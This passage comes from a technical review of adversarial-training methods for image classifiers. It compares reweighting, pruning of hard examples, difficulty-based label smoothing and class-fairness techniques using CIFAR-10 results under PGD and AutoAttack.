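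Their method trains on both attacked versions of each image, weights each version by how well its own attack did, and gives every image a minimum total weight. Adding the minimum raised a ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.80% to 48.60% when the added weight went to the clean image, and to 48.90% when it went to the PGD version. In the same trial, standard adversarial training scored 48.57% and GAIRAT scored 32.57%. The method therefore avoided GAIRAT's loss of accuracy, but the trial does not show that reweighting is better than treating all images alike.

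Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues likewise blame the losses on earlier methods giving too little influence to less vulnerable examples. Their vulnerability-aware weight is

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)+\beta$$

The weight is large when the network is unsure about the clean image and the attack changes the prediction a lot, and it never falls below β. In the version for standard training, α is 7, γ is 10 and β is 0.007. Suppose the attack changes the predictions for two images by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.5. If the network gives the true class a clean probability of 0.3 for one image and 0.9 for the other, their weights are 0.181 and 0.0074. The ratio of about 24 is still steep, but far below GAIRAT's 22,000.

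This version raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy from 51.58% to 56.42% under PGD, but only from 47.92% to 48.21% under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between runs. On a Wide ResNet, the scores under AutoAttack were 51.90% and 51.94%. Removing most of the weight from the safe images did not reduce overall robustness, but the vulnerable images gained almost no robustness that withstood a strong attack. Using only the part of the weight that depends on clean confidence gave the familiar pattern of a gain under PGD (2.9 points) and a loss under AutoAttack (2.4 points).

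The version for TRADES did better, with 51.03% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 48.32% for ordinary TRADES. But no image loses weight in this version. The minimum β of 1.6 multiplies a base penalty of 5, so every image has a penalty of at least 8, while ordinary TRADES used a penalty of 4 for every image on the same network. The stronger penalty could explain part of the gain, and would also fit the fall in clean accuracy from 83.56% to 82.03%. A fairer test would compare the method with ordinary TRADES at the same average penalty.

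### Stronger attacks on safe images

The vulnerability-aware budgets of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, leave the loss weights alone and change how far the training attack may go. Their margin-based version sets an image's training budget to

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}$$

where ε is 8/255 and PM is the probability margin of the clean image. For standard training on CIFAR-10, α is 0.58. An image with a margin of 0.8 then gets a budget of 12.7/255, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 gets 6.0/255. The budget therefore goes up for safe images and down for misclassified ones. The researchers reason that an ordinary attack barely raises the loss on a safe image, so the network learns little from it unless the attack is stronger.

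This is close to the opposite of GAIRAT. Safe images get more difficult practice instead of being ignored, and the gains persist under strong attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet under AutoAttack at the usual budget:

| Training method | Fixed budget | Budget set by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.92% | 54.16% |
| MART | 51.11% | 53.80% |
| TRADES | 53.06% | 54.38% |

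In the same study, Zeng and colleagues' weighting method scored 50.01% under AutoAttack, about two points below standard training, although it scored slightly higher than standard training under PGD. The images it gave less weight therefore seem to matter against a strong enough attack.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian also tested a version that uses the spread of the predicted probabilities instead of the margin. This version never lowers a budget below 8/255, yet it did just as well with standard training, reaching 54.08%. The benefit therefore probably comes from stronger attacks on safe images rather than milder ones on misclassified images.

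It is less clear that the budgets have to vary between images. Most training images have positive margins, so the method raises the average budget (a margin of 0.5 gives 10.7/255). Training also begins with 80 passes at 4/255, which makes the later, larger budgets easier to learn from. A single larger budget after the same start might provide some of the benefit. DAFA, by contrast, raises budgets for weak classes, and in its experiments the class with the larger budget did better. If that also holds here, giving larger budgets to safe images could widen the gap between classes even while raising the average.

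### Attacking only a quarter of each batch

Selective adversarial training tries to save computation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of the images in each batch and train on clean versions of the whole batch as well. An image's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\text{logit margin}|}$$

An image with a logit margin of 0.5 is therefore about ten times as likely to be picked as one with a margin of 5. An image that the network gets badly wrong, with a margin of −5, is as unlikely to be picked as a safe one with a margin of 5, because the formula does not depend on the sign. The earlier weighting methods give the badly misclassified images the most weight, so this trial concentrates training more closely on the boundary.

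They compared the method with attacking every image and with attacking a random quarter. The results on CIFAR-10 come from a ResNet18 and 40 steps of PGD:

| Images attacked in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

Selective training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a reduction of 22%, although the paper describes it as nearly a twofold speed-up. If each pass of an image through the network and back counts as one unit, attacking every image takes 11 units per image, ten for the attack and one for training. The selective method attacks only a quarter of the images and takes about 3.75 units per image, so it could in principle be almost three times as fast. Overhead outside these passes probably accounts for much of the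 gap between this estimate and the measured time.

The gain in robustness is much less certain. Choosing images by margin scored 2.2 points higher than attacking every image, but Ye and colleagues give one figure per method and no variation between runs. Their baseline is also weak, at 38.02% under PGD, when ResNet18s with standard adversarial training scored between about 49% and 53% in the other trials. Even the selective method therefore falls well short of ordinary results. They list AutoAttack among their tests but report accuracies only for PGD, the attack under which GAIRAT and MAIL-AT had looked successful.

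Choosing images by margin did 10 points better than choosing a random quarter. This comparison better isolates the effect of the choice, because both methods attack the same number of images. Part of this gap may still come from a poor training run, since the network trained on a random quarter had lower clean accuracy than the one trained on attacks alone, and training on more clean images should normally raise it. Still, the result agrees with Raina and Gales, who found that attacking a well-chosen 40% of images was enough for competitive gains when they trained an ordinary network further.

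The network still learns the labels of the other three quarters of each batch from their clean versions, whereas GAIRAT's safe images drop out of training. A new random draw in each pass also gives every image some chance of being selected for attack. This may prevent the flat logits that probably caused GAIRAT's failure, but only a test with AutoAttack would show whether the images the method rarely attacks stay robust.

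## Trials that remove hard examples or soften their training

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT give the most weight to training images that the network gets badly wrong. Other researchers think such images do more harm than good in adversarial training, so they remove the images, soften their labels or attack them less.

### Dropping the hardest images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee and colleagues scored each training image by how often a network misclassified it during the first 90 passes over the data. They then compared Wide ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with networks trained without the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest. The table gives robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack at 8/255:

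| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 percentage points, while removing the easiest fifth lowered it by 2.1. The gain is unexpected because robust networks need more training data than ordinary ones, so losing a fifth of the images would normally make a network weaker. The hardest images were still useful for accuracy without an attack, which fell by 2.5 points when they were removed.

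Removing more than the hardest 20% reduced the gain, and the benefit was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets. In a second comparison, the network trained on all the examples for 90 passes and then continued without the hardest 10%. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% at 8/255 and from 71.96% to 72.64% at 4/255, but fell from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2/255.

GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack, while pruning did the opposite. Removing the hardest 10% of examples lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 56.44% to 56.18% but raised it under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack, so misleading gradients can't explain the gain. The gain is small, though, and the paper gives only one figure per network, with no measure of variation between runs.

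### The memorisation test

Lee and colleagues think that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them. To test this, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both networks on those images. Robust accuracy on them was 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many correctly under attack.

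The 0% partly reflects how the images were chosen. A network kept getting these images wrong even while training on them, so a network trained without them could hardly do well. The test does show that none of the first network's perfect score came from what it learned from the other 45,000 images.

Training on hard images alone gives more direct evidence. The table compares networks trained on only 10,000 images, with robust accuracy again at 8/255:

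| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image scores 10%, so training on the hard images gave the network no useful robustness at this budget. Training on them did help at 2/255, where the network reached a robust accuracy of 22.54%, compared with 62.00% for the network trained on the easy images. Whether an image is too hard to help therefore depends on the budget.

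The first column also suggests that most of the hard images have correct labels, since a network that learned from mostly wrong labels could not classify 77.60% of new images correctly. The labels matter because fitting wrong ones exactly can make a network vulnerable, as the label-noise theorem showed.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set, a tenth of the total. Clean accuracy at the end of training fell from 86.82% to 82.31%, but robust accuracy barely changed, from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing these images instead of relabeling them raised robust accuracy to 48.81%.

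### The link with robust overfitting

These final robust accuracies are well below the 51.80% in the first table because of robust overfitting. Researchers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, late in training. When Lee and colleagues did this, their networks' robust accuracy began to rise on hard training images and fall on test images, but hardly changed on easy training images.

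To test for cause and effect, they trained a network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 randomly chosen images until the learning rate fell, then continued training on different subsets. Test robust accuracy went down when the hard images stayed in and up when they were removed.

Pruning seems to prevent only part of the overfitting. If the full dataset can achieve roughly 51.80% before overfitting sets in, the drop to 46.07% is 5.7 points, and removing the hardest tenth of examples recovered 2.7 points. Stopping at the best point in training recovers all 5.7 without removing any examples. When Lee and colleagues compared networks at their best points, removing the hardest tenth added only 0.8 points. Early stopping, which most recent trials already use, may therefore provide much of the benefit of pruning.

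Researchers also disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, note that some blame the memorisation of examples with a large loss, while others blame examples with a small loss and the growing differences between them and the large-loss examples. The pruning experiments support the first explanation but do not rule out a contribution from the second.

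### A model with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues also give a two-class model in which hard examples reduce robustness. Each input has one robust feature, d non-robust features and one memorisation feature. For a normal example with label y = ±1, they are

$$x_0\sim N(\eta y,1),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim N(\beta\eta y,1),\qquad x_{d+1}=0$$

with βη < ε < η, so an attacker can reverse the average of a non-robust feature but not of the robust one. In a hard example, the robust feature is 0. The memorisation feature has an average of ηy during training, which makes it look robust, but an average of only βηy in a new hard example.

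Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard training examples, it weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. Adding hard examples therefore shifts weight to the memorisation feature, which resists attack only on the training data. The paper proves that adding hard examples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal examples. On new hard examples, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls.

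The model assumes much of what it is meant to explain, namely that hard examples have no robust features and that what the network learns from them fails under attack at test time. The memorisation test and the training on hard images alone check this assumption, and Lee and colleagues say the results support it to some degree.

The proofs of the theorems also assume that b is not 0 in the classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x + b. But the two classes are equally common mirror images, so the natural choice is b = 0. Accuracy on normal examples is then Φ(η) without an attack and Φ(η − ε) with one, however many hard examples the training set contains.

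Even an off-centre threshold produces only a small effect in the model. With b = 0.5, η − ε = 0.5 and 40,000 normal training examples, adding 10,000 hard ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 67.1% to 66.9%. The experiments are much better evidence of harm from hard examples than the model is.

### Softer labels for harder images

Pruning needs a cut-off, and the best one varies with the dataset and the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping every image and softening its label, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing. An ordinary label tells the network to give the true class a probability of 1. Their method lowers this target to

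$$1-(1-\lambda)s$$

where s is the image's difficulty score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the remainder equally. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5. An image with a score of 0.2 then has a target of 0.9 for its own class and about 0.011 for each of the other nine, while the hardest image has targets of 0.5 and 0.056. The score counts errors on unperturbed images during the first 90 passes, and the soft labels apply for the last 20.

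The table gives robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack at 8/255. "Uniform smoothing" means the same soft label for every image:

| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
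| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

On CIFAR-10, the average target for the true class was almost the same under both kinds of smoothing (0.900 and 0.897), so the two-point difference must come from how the method distributes the smoothing among the images. Clean accuracy stayed at 87.13%, so this method also avoids the main drawback of pruning. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose by less, from 54.08% to 55.19%.

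On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but raised it by only 6.8 points under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 the gains were similar, at 2.0 points under PGD and 2.2 under the stronger attack, so there is no such sign of masking. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, also succeeded slightly less often after smoothing.

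In another trial, they lowered the loss weight of hard images, which GAIRAT raises, instead of softening the labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.80% to 53.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 86.10%. Soft labels did better on both measures, possibly because an image with a small weight still pushes the network towards complete confidence in its label.

### Earlier arguments for gentler training

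Researchers had argued for gentler training on boundary examples well before these experiments. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) objected to using one perturbation budget for every image. If an image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, is 3/255 and the budget is 8/255, training lowers the loss well past the boundary. That loss can fall even while the boundary moves closer to the image. They proved that fixed-budget training is guaranteed to increase the margin only when the budget equals the margin. A smaller budget raises a lower bound on the margin, and a larger one raises only an upper bound.

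Max-margin adversarial training gives each correctly classified image a budget equal to its current estimated margin. It first runs PGD, then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction changes, and trains on the image at that point. If the margin grows to 5/255, so does the budget. The method trains only on the clean version of an image if the image is misclassified or its margin exceeds a chosen maximum.

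Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After fixed-budget training, 37.8% had a straight-line margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. They say that fixed-budget training "gives up" on these images. By their account, gentler attacks help weak images rather than neglect them, so max-margin training does not fit clearly into either camp.

This comparison used an ℓ2 training budget of 2.5, about five times the usual one on CIFAR-10, and overshooting the margin is most likely to matter when the budget is large. The paper's other results fit this. Training at an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 failed, with a clean accuracy of 10.90%, but raising the budget gradually from zero over 50 passes through the training data gave 58.36%. At 8/255, the gradual increase made almost no difference to robust accuracy (46.19% compared with 46.47%).

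At 8/255, one version of max-margin training had a robust accuracy of 47.18% under a large set of PGD attacks, slightly above the 46.47% of fixed-budget training. A later compilation by Wang and colleagues lists the method at 37.20% under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, which is similar to the ResNet18. GAIRAT and MAIL score 37.70% and 39.60% in the same table. These figures come from several papers and are not always consistent. For CIFAR-100, the compilation gives MAIL a robust accuracy of 22.44% in one table and 16.70% in another. Still, the figures suggest that gentler treatment does not guarantee good results under AutoAttack.

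*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that adversarial training pushes the boundary farther from some examples than robustness requires, and suggests that this excess margin may be why clean accuracy falls. As the perturbation budget grows, more examples near the boundary cross it when perturbed and land among natural examples of the other class, so the network has to fit conflicting labels in the same region.

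Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried to limit the excess margin with a method called HAT, which adds artificial "helper" examples to the training data. In the compilation by Wang and colleagues, HAT has a clean accuracy of 59.19% on CIFAR-100 and a robust accuracy of 23.75%. Their own network with standard adversarial training scored 56.56% and 25.02%, so HAT appears to have raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness somewhat. Hameed and Buesser report that combining helper examples with methods for preventing robust overfitting raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

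Dong and colleagues applied temporal ensembling, a method closer to label smoothing, to adversarial training. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each attacked image and penalises new predictions that differ from that average. The rationale is that full confidence in one class may be the wrong target for every point around an image close to a decision boundary. In a trial by Lee and colleagues, temporal ensembling raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.84%, and smoothing by difficulty raised it to 53.98%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 85.83% with temporal ensembling and to 86.17% with smoothing by difficulty.

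### Weaker attacks on boundary examples alone

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the treatment of boundary examples, which none of these methods shows. Using a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they singled out correctly classified images that an attack could flip at 0.8/255. They trained one network with the full perturbation budget for these images, one with a budget of 0.8/255 and one with no perturbation. The other correctly classified images kept the full budget. They then did the reverse by weakening the attacks on the other correctly classified images. They never perturbed misclassified images.

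Weakening the attacks on boundary examples hardly changed the network's robustness, and limiting those attacks to a budget of 0.8/255 improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images badly damaged robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full perturbations of boundary examples act mostly as noise, which complicates the decision boundary without helping the network generalize to new images.

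But the two groups were probably very unequal in size. Wang and colleagues do not state how many images met their criterion, but the share is likely to be small, since Crawford and colleagues found only 4.6% of test images attackable even at 3/255. Changing the training of a few per cent of images would have a limited effect whichever images they were. A useful control would weaken the attacks on a random sample of the same size from the other images. If that also left robustness unchanged, the experiment would provide little evidence about boundary examples in particular.

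The resulting method attacks boundary examples at a tenth of the budget and adds a consistency term. This term trains the network so that its prediction for a weighted average of two attacked versions of an image matches the same weighted average of its predictions for the unattacked versions, with weights that vary during training. On a ResNet18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. An earlier method with a simpler consistency term reached 83.42% and 47.72% without treating boundary examples differently, so the weaker attacks may account for little of the gain.

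### Whether the network over-learns its failures

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) questions whether networks learn too little from the images on which attacks still succeed. Wang and Liu measured how much an attack at 8/255 changes the logits of test images. In an adversarially trained network, the logits changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for images that survived. In an ordinarily trained network, tested with random noise, the logits changed more for the failures.

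Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training has made the network too insensitive to perturbations of the images it fails on. They think the failures occur because the decision boundary is in the wrong place, and that making the network even less sensitive would not move it.

The measurement may have a simpler explanation, which is that some images start closer to the decision boundary. Suppose an attack reduces one image's logit margin from 6 to 2 and another's from 2 to −1. The attack succeeds only on the second image, although it changes that image's margin less. This does not show that the network learned the second image too well. The images counted as failures also include some that the network misclassified before the attack.

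Their remedy penalises uneven changes in the logits along the line from an image to its attacked version, so that half the perturbation produces about half the change. It raised a ResNet18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.20% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell from 47.62% to 47.47%. Because the penalty applies to every image, these results do not test whether failures need different treatment.

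### Whether the two camps disagree

Most of these trials used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, but they singled out different images. The table compares the changes in robust accuracy. The first three rows come from ResNet18s under AutoAttack and the next three from Wide ResNets under adaptive auto attack. The last experiment appears only as curves:

| Method | Images it singles out | Treatment | Change in robust accuracy |
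|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Flip within a few PGD steps, or already wrong | Nearly all the weight | −11.6 points |
| MAIL-AT | Attack drives them deep into the wrong class | Most of the weight | −0.7 |
| MAIL-TRADES | Low margin under attack | Moderately larger penalty | +2.5 |
| Pruning | Hardest 20% | Removed | +1.6 |
| Lower weights | Hard, by degree | Smaller loss | +1.4 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | Hard, by degree | Softer labels | +2.2 |
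| Boundary perturbation | Correct, but flip at 0.8/255 | Weaker attack or none | Little change |

In most results, robustness falls when training gives some of the largest weights to images that the network persistently gets wrong, as GAIRAT and MAIL-AT do, and rises when training removes these images, lowers their weights or softens their labels. GAIRAT also stops training on safe images, which is another likely cause of its lower robustness, so its result alone doesn't show that hard images are harmful. Experiments by Lee and colleagues show the harm more directly.

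The boundary-perturbation experiment excludes misclassified images and most of the images that an attack at 8/255 can flip. Its finding that the remaining images need full-strength attacks is therefore compatible with the gain from MAIL-TRADES, which gives extra weight to images across a much wider range of margins.

Focusing defence effort on a few examples may still help most if those examples are images that the network can classify correctly and an attack can still make it misclassify, but that are not already very close to the decision boundary. None of these trials used AutoAttack to compare extra effort on that group with extra effort on an equal number of other images.

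Max-margin training and the vulnerability-aware method of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian both give larger perturbation budgets to images farther from the boundary, whereas DAFA gives them to weak classes. The vulnerability-aware method did well under AutoAttack, but max-margin training scored poorly. This may be because max-margin training cuts the budget almost to nothing for images near the boundary, while the vulnerability-aware method lowers it only moderately.

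### The effect on weak classes

Lee and colleagues found that hard images come disproportionately from the bird, cat, deer, dog and frog classes, so pruning removes far more images of these animals than of vehicles. When the researchers removed the same number of hard images from every class, most of the gain in robust accuracy disappeared. Unrestricted pruning raised a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while balanced pruning raised it only to 54.22%. Three other measures of difficulty gave similar results.

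Pruning may therefore improve the average partly by sacrificing performance on weak classes. The fall in clean accuracy would also be worrying if it were concentrated in them. If those five classes accounted for the whole 2.5-point loss from removing 10,000 hard images, each would lose 5 points on average. The paper does not report pruning results by class, so their actual losses are unknown.

It does report robust accuracy for smoothing by difficulty, but only for two halves of the dataset. The weak half consists of the five classes above. With standard adversarial training, the weak half's robust accuracy rose from 35.98% to 39.44% and the strong half's from 67.62% to 68.66%, so the gap narrowed by 2.4 points. With TRADES, the weak half gained only 0.6 points, from 39.52% to 40.16%. The overall averages imply that the strong half gained about 1.6 points, so the gap widened slightly.

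Even these results could hide a loss in a single class, such as cats, because Wang and colleagues, Wang and Liu, and Ding and colleagues report only averages over all classes in their main results. It is therefore also not known whether training with weaker attacks on boundary examples leaves the weakest class less protected.

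## Trials that protect the weakest classes and groups

Other researchers focus on the weak classes and judge a defence mainly by the robust accuracy of its worst class, whereas pruning aims to raise the average. One of their methods, DAFA, moves training weight from strong classes to similar weak ones. Other methods change each class's weight, perturbation budget or labels, make hard examples more varied, or train directly for whichever class is doing worst.

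### Class weights and class budgets

Xu and colleagues followed their audit of CIFAR-10 with a remedy called Fair Robust Learning. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and limits how far any class may lag behind the average. One limit, τ₁, applies to a class's clean error, and another, τ₂, to its boundary error, the share of its images that are attackable. After each round of further training, the method measures both errors on held-out images and updates the extra weight φ on each class's loss. For clean error, the update is

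$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\alpha\,(R_i-\bar R-\tau_1)$$

where Rᵢ is the clean error of class i, R̄ is the average over all classes, and the step size α is 0.05. If cats have a clean error of 34%, the average is 16% and the limit is 5 points, cats are 13 points over the limit and their extra weight grows by 0.0065. It keeps growing until cats are within the limit.

Weights helped with clean errors but much less with attacks. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error of deer to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, fewer deer were attackable, but the network got more of them wrong without an attack. They therefore added a rule that raises a class's training budget:

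$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\varepsilon_i\,e^{\alpha(B_i-\tau_2)}$$

Here Bᵢ is the boundary error of class i. With the same step size, the rule raises the budget of a class with a boundary error of 50% and a limit of 5% by 2.3% per round, up to a maximum budget of 16/255. As printed, the rule compares Bᵢ with the limit, not with the average plus the limit, so it would raise the budget of nearly every class, and raise it fastest for weak classes.

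Under PGD, weights and budgets together raised the worst class's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 17.3% to 30.5% and the average from 43.6% to 47.3%. If the same class stayed worst, the other nine on average gained about 2.6 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2.4 points of clean accuracy. On SVHN, average clean accuracy also rose, from 90.6% to 92.3%. PGD was the only attack used for these results. The method also missed its targets on test images. With both limits set to 5 points, the worst clean error on CIFAR-10 was 9.8 points above the average, and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above.

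Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, looked at Fair Robust Learning class by class and concluded that it had achieved fairness by making the strong classes worse. They blame the attacks used in training. Images in some classes need far fewer attack steps to cross the decision boundary, so a fixed number of steps pushes them well past it, and the perturbed images tend to land in the same few classes. Their method, balance training, stops each attack at the boundary and trains on the last version of the image that the network gets right and the first that it gets wrong. An extra loss term pushes the predictions for both towards an even spread over all classes.

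They report a worst-class robust error about ten points lower than after standard adversarial training, with similar or better results for the strong classes, but their main results also rely on PGD attacks. When *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* repeated the method on SVHN, average robust accuracy was 41.55% under PGD and only 24.59% under AutoAttack. A drop that large suggests misleading gradients, as with GAIRAT. A term that rewards evenly spread predictions could well cause this problem by flattening the logits.

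Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *CFA* that different classes do best with different training settings. Their method trains a network from scratch and keeps adjusting each class's budget and regularisation according to that class's robust accuracy on held-out images. The weakest class's robust accuracy can swing from one training pass to the next even when the average across classes has settled. Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training smooths out these swings, and CFA adds a fairness threshold to exclude versions that do too badly on the weakest class.

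Class budgets can also help when some classes are rare. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a two-class Gaussian model, the right pair of budgets puts the boundary exactly halfway between the classes even if one is more common. Suppose the centres are at −2 and +2, the standard deviations are 1, and the class at −2 is twice as common. If both classes have a training budget of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.23, on the rare class's side. Raising only the rare class's budget, to 1.07, moves the threshold to the midpoint, 0. With these centres, no pair of budgets can put the threshold at the midpoint once one class is more than about 7.4 times as common as the other.

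They tested the method on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had ten times as many images as its rarest. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.28% to 16.32% under PGD, compared with 15.23% for DAFA and 15.41% for CFA. Average robust accuracy over all classes rose too, and the method also helped under AutoAttack.

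### Training for the worst class

Instead of setting limits for every class, a defender can make the worst class the objective. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, replace the average loss of standard adversarial training with

$$\min_\theta\max_k R_k(\theta)$$

where Rₖ is now the average loss of class k under attack. They treat this as a game in which the network tries to lower the loss while an opponent spreads weight over the classes so as to raise it. The opponent uses a method called the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies each class's weight after every round by a factor that grows exponentially with the class's loss. Suppose the step size is 0.1, cats have a loss of 1.5 and automobiles 0.5. The weight of cats relative to automobiles then grows by about 10.5% per round, reaching 2.7 times its starting value after ten rounds. If cats improve until deer are the worst class, deer start to gain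 weight fastest.

An opponent free to put all the weight on one class can make training unstable and leave the network learning little about the others. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, class optimal distribution training, therefore limits how far the weights can move from equality. The limit, η, also makes it possible to calculate the opponent's best choice directly:

$$w_k=\frac1K\Big(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\Big)$$

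K is the number of classes, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses. For a ResNet18, η is 0.3. A class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean then gets 2.1 times the ordinary weight, and a class one standard deviation below the mean gets 0.45 times. Using these weights amounts to minimising

$$\bar R+\sqrt{\eta}\,s$$

so the method penalises the spread between classes, much like the variance penalty that Ma and colleagues tried with little success.

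The formula is flawed because it can give strong classes negative weights, which makes training raise their loss instead of lowering it. At η = 0.3, a class gets a negative weight if its loss is more than 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. At η = 0.8, the value used for a Wide ResNet, the threshold is only 1.1 standard deviations, and with ten classes the strongest may often be that far below the mean. The damage seems limited in practice. Under PGD, the ResNet18 did slightly worse on some strong classes than networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES, but much better on cats and deer.

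*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) limits the weights with the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which keeps them positive. In its own comparison under AutoAttack, its method was more robust on the worst class than CFA and WAT and lost less average robustness.

### Sharper labels for weak classes

A defender can also change only the training labels. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained a ResNet18 on soft labels that gave every image's true class a target of 0.8. They then raised the target to 0.95 for weak classes and lowered it to 0.65 for strong ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two weakest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average barely changed (52.12% and 52.36%). Sharper labels push the network harder towards the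 right answer, so the change works somewhat like a class weight.

Their full method gets its labels from a larger robust network, the teacher, and adjusts their sharpness with a temperature for each class. Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a cat are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the target for "cat" is 0.67. Dividing the logits by 0.5 raises it to 0.87, and dividing them by 5 lowers it to 0.40. After each pass over the data, the temperature of class k changes to

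$$T_k\leftarrow T_k-0.1\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

where R is the student network's loss on the class. The class farthest from the average changes by 0.1, and the others change in proportion. Attacked and unattacked images have separate temperatures.

This looks like the opposite of difficulty proportional label smoothing, which gives the softest labels to the hardest images, most of which come from weak classes. Yet both methods raised the robust accuracy of weak classes in at least some trials. They may be compatible, because the teacher will probably still give a blurred cat a softer label than a clear one, whatever temperature is used for cats. Nobody seems to have tested softer labels for hard images together with sharper labels for weak classes.

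Two further trials help isolate the effect of the labels. In the first, which used no teacher, adjusting label softness by class instead of softening all labels equally raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.0% to 25.7% and lowered the average from 47.16% to 46.09%. In the second, which compared two methods with the same teacher and basic training method, class temperatures gave a worst-class accuracy of 31.0%, while changing class weights gave 25.4%.

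### More varied hard examples

Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, argue that whole classes are too coarse a unit. They identify hard examples by their high loss and find that making these examples more diverse narrows the gap between classes. Their method, FairAT, augments the hard examples. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, they report gains of 2.13 points in average robustness and 4.50 points for the worst class. If the same class stayed worst, the other nine also gained, by about 1.9 points on average.

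The pruning experiments suggest that adversarial training fits hard images only by memorising them. If so, showing the network more varied versions of these images might make memorisation harder. Augmentation also keeps the images that pruning removes, which may be why it can help the weakest class and the average at the same time.

### Results under the same attack

Two of the papers reran several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and AutoAttack at 8/255. In the table, the average for the other nine classes follows from the published figures, because all ten classes have the same number of test images. The figures on the left come from Zhao and colleagues, and those on the right from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*:

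| Training method | Average | Worst class | Other nine | Average | Worst class | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.8% | 49.7% | 47.01% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.9% | 50.6% | 49.52% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
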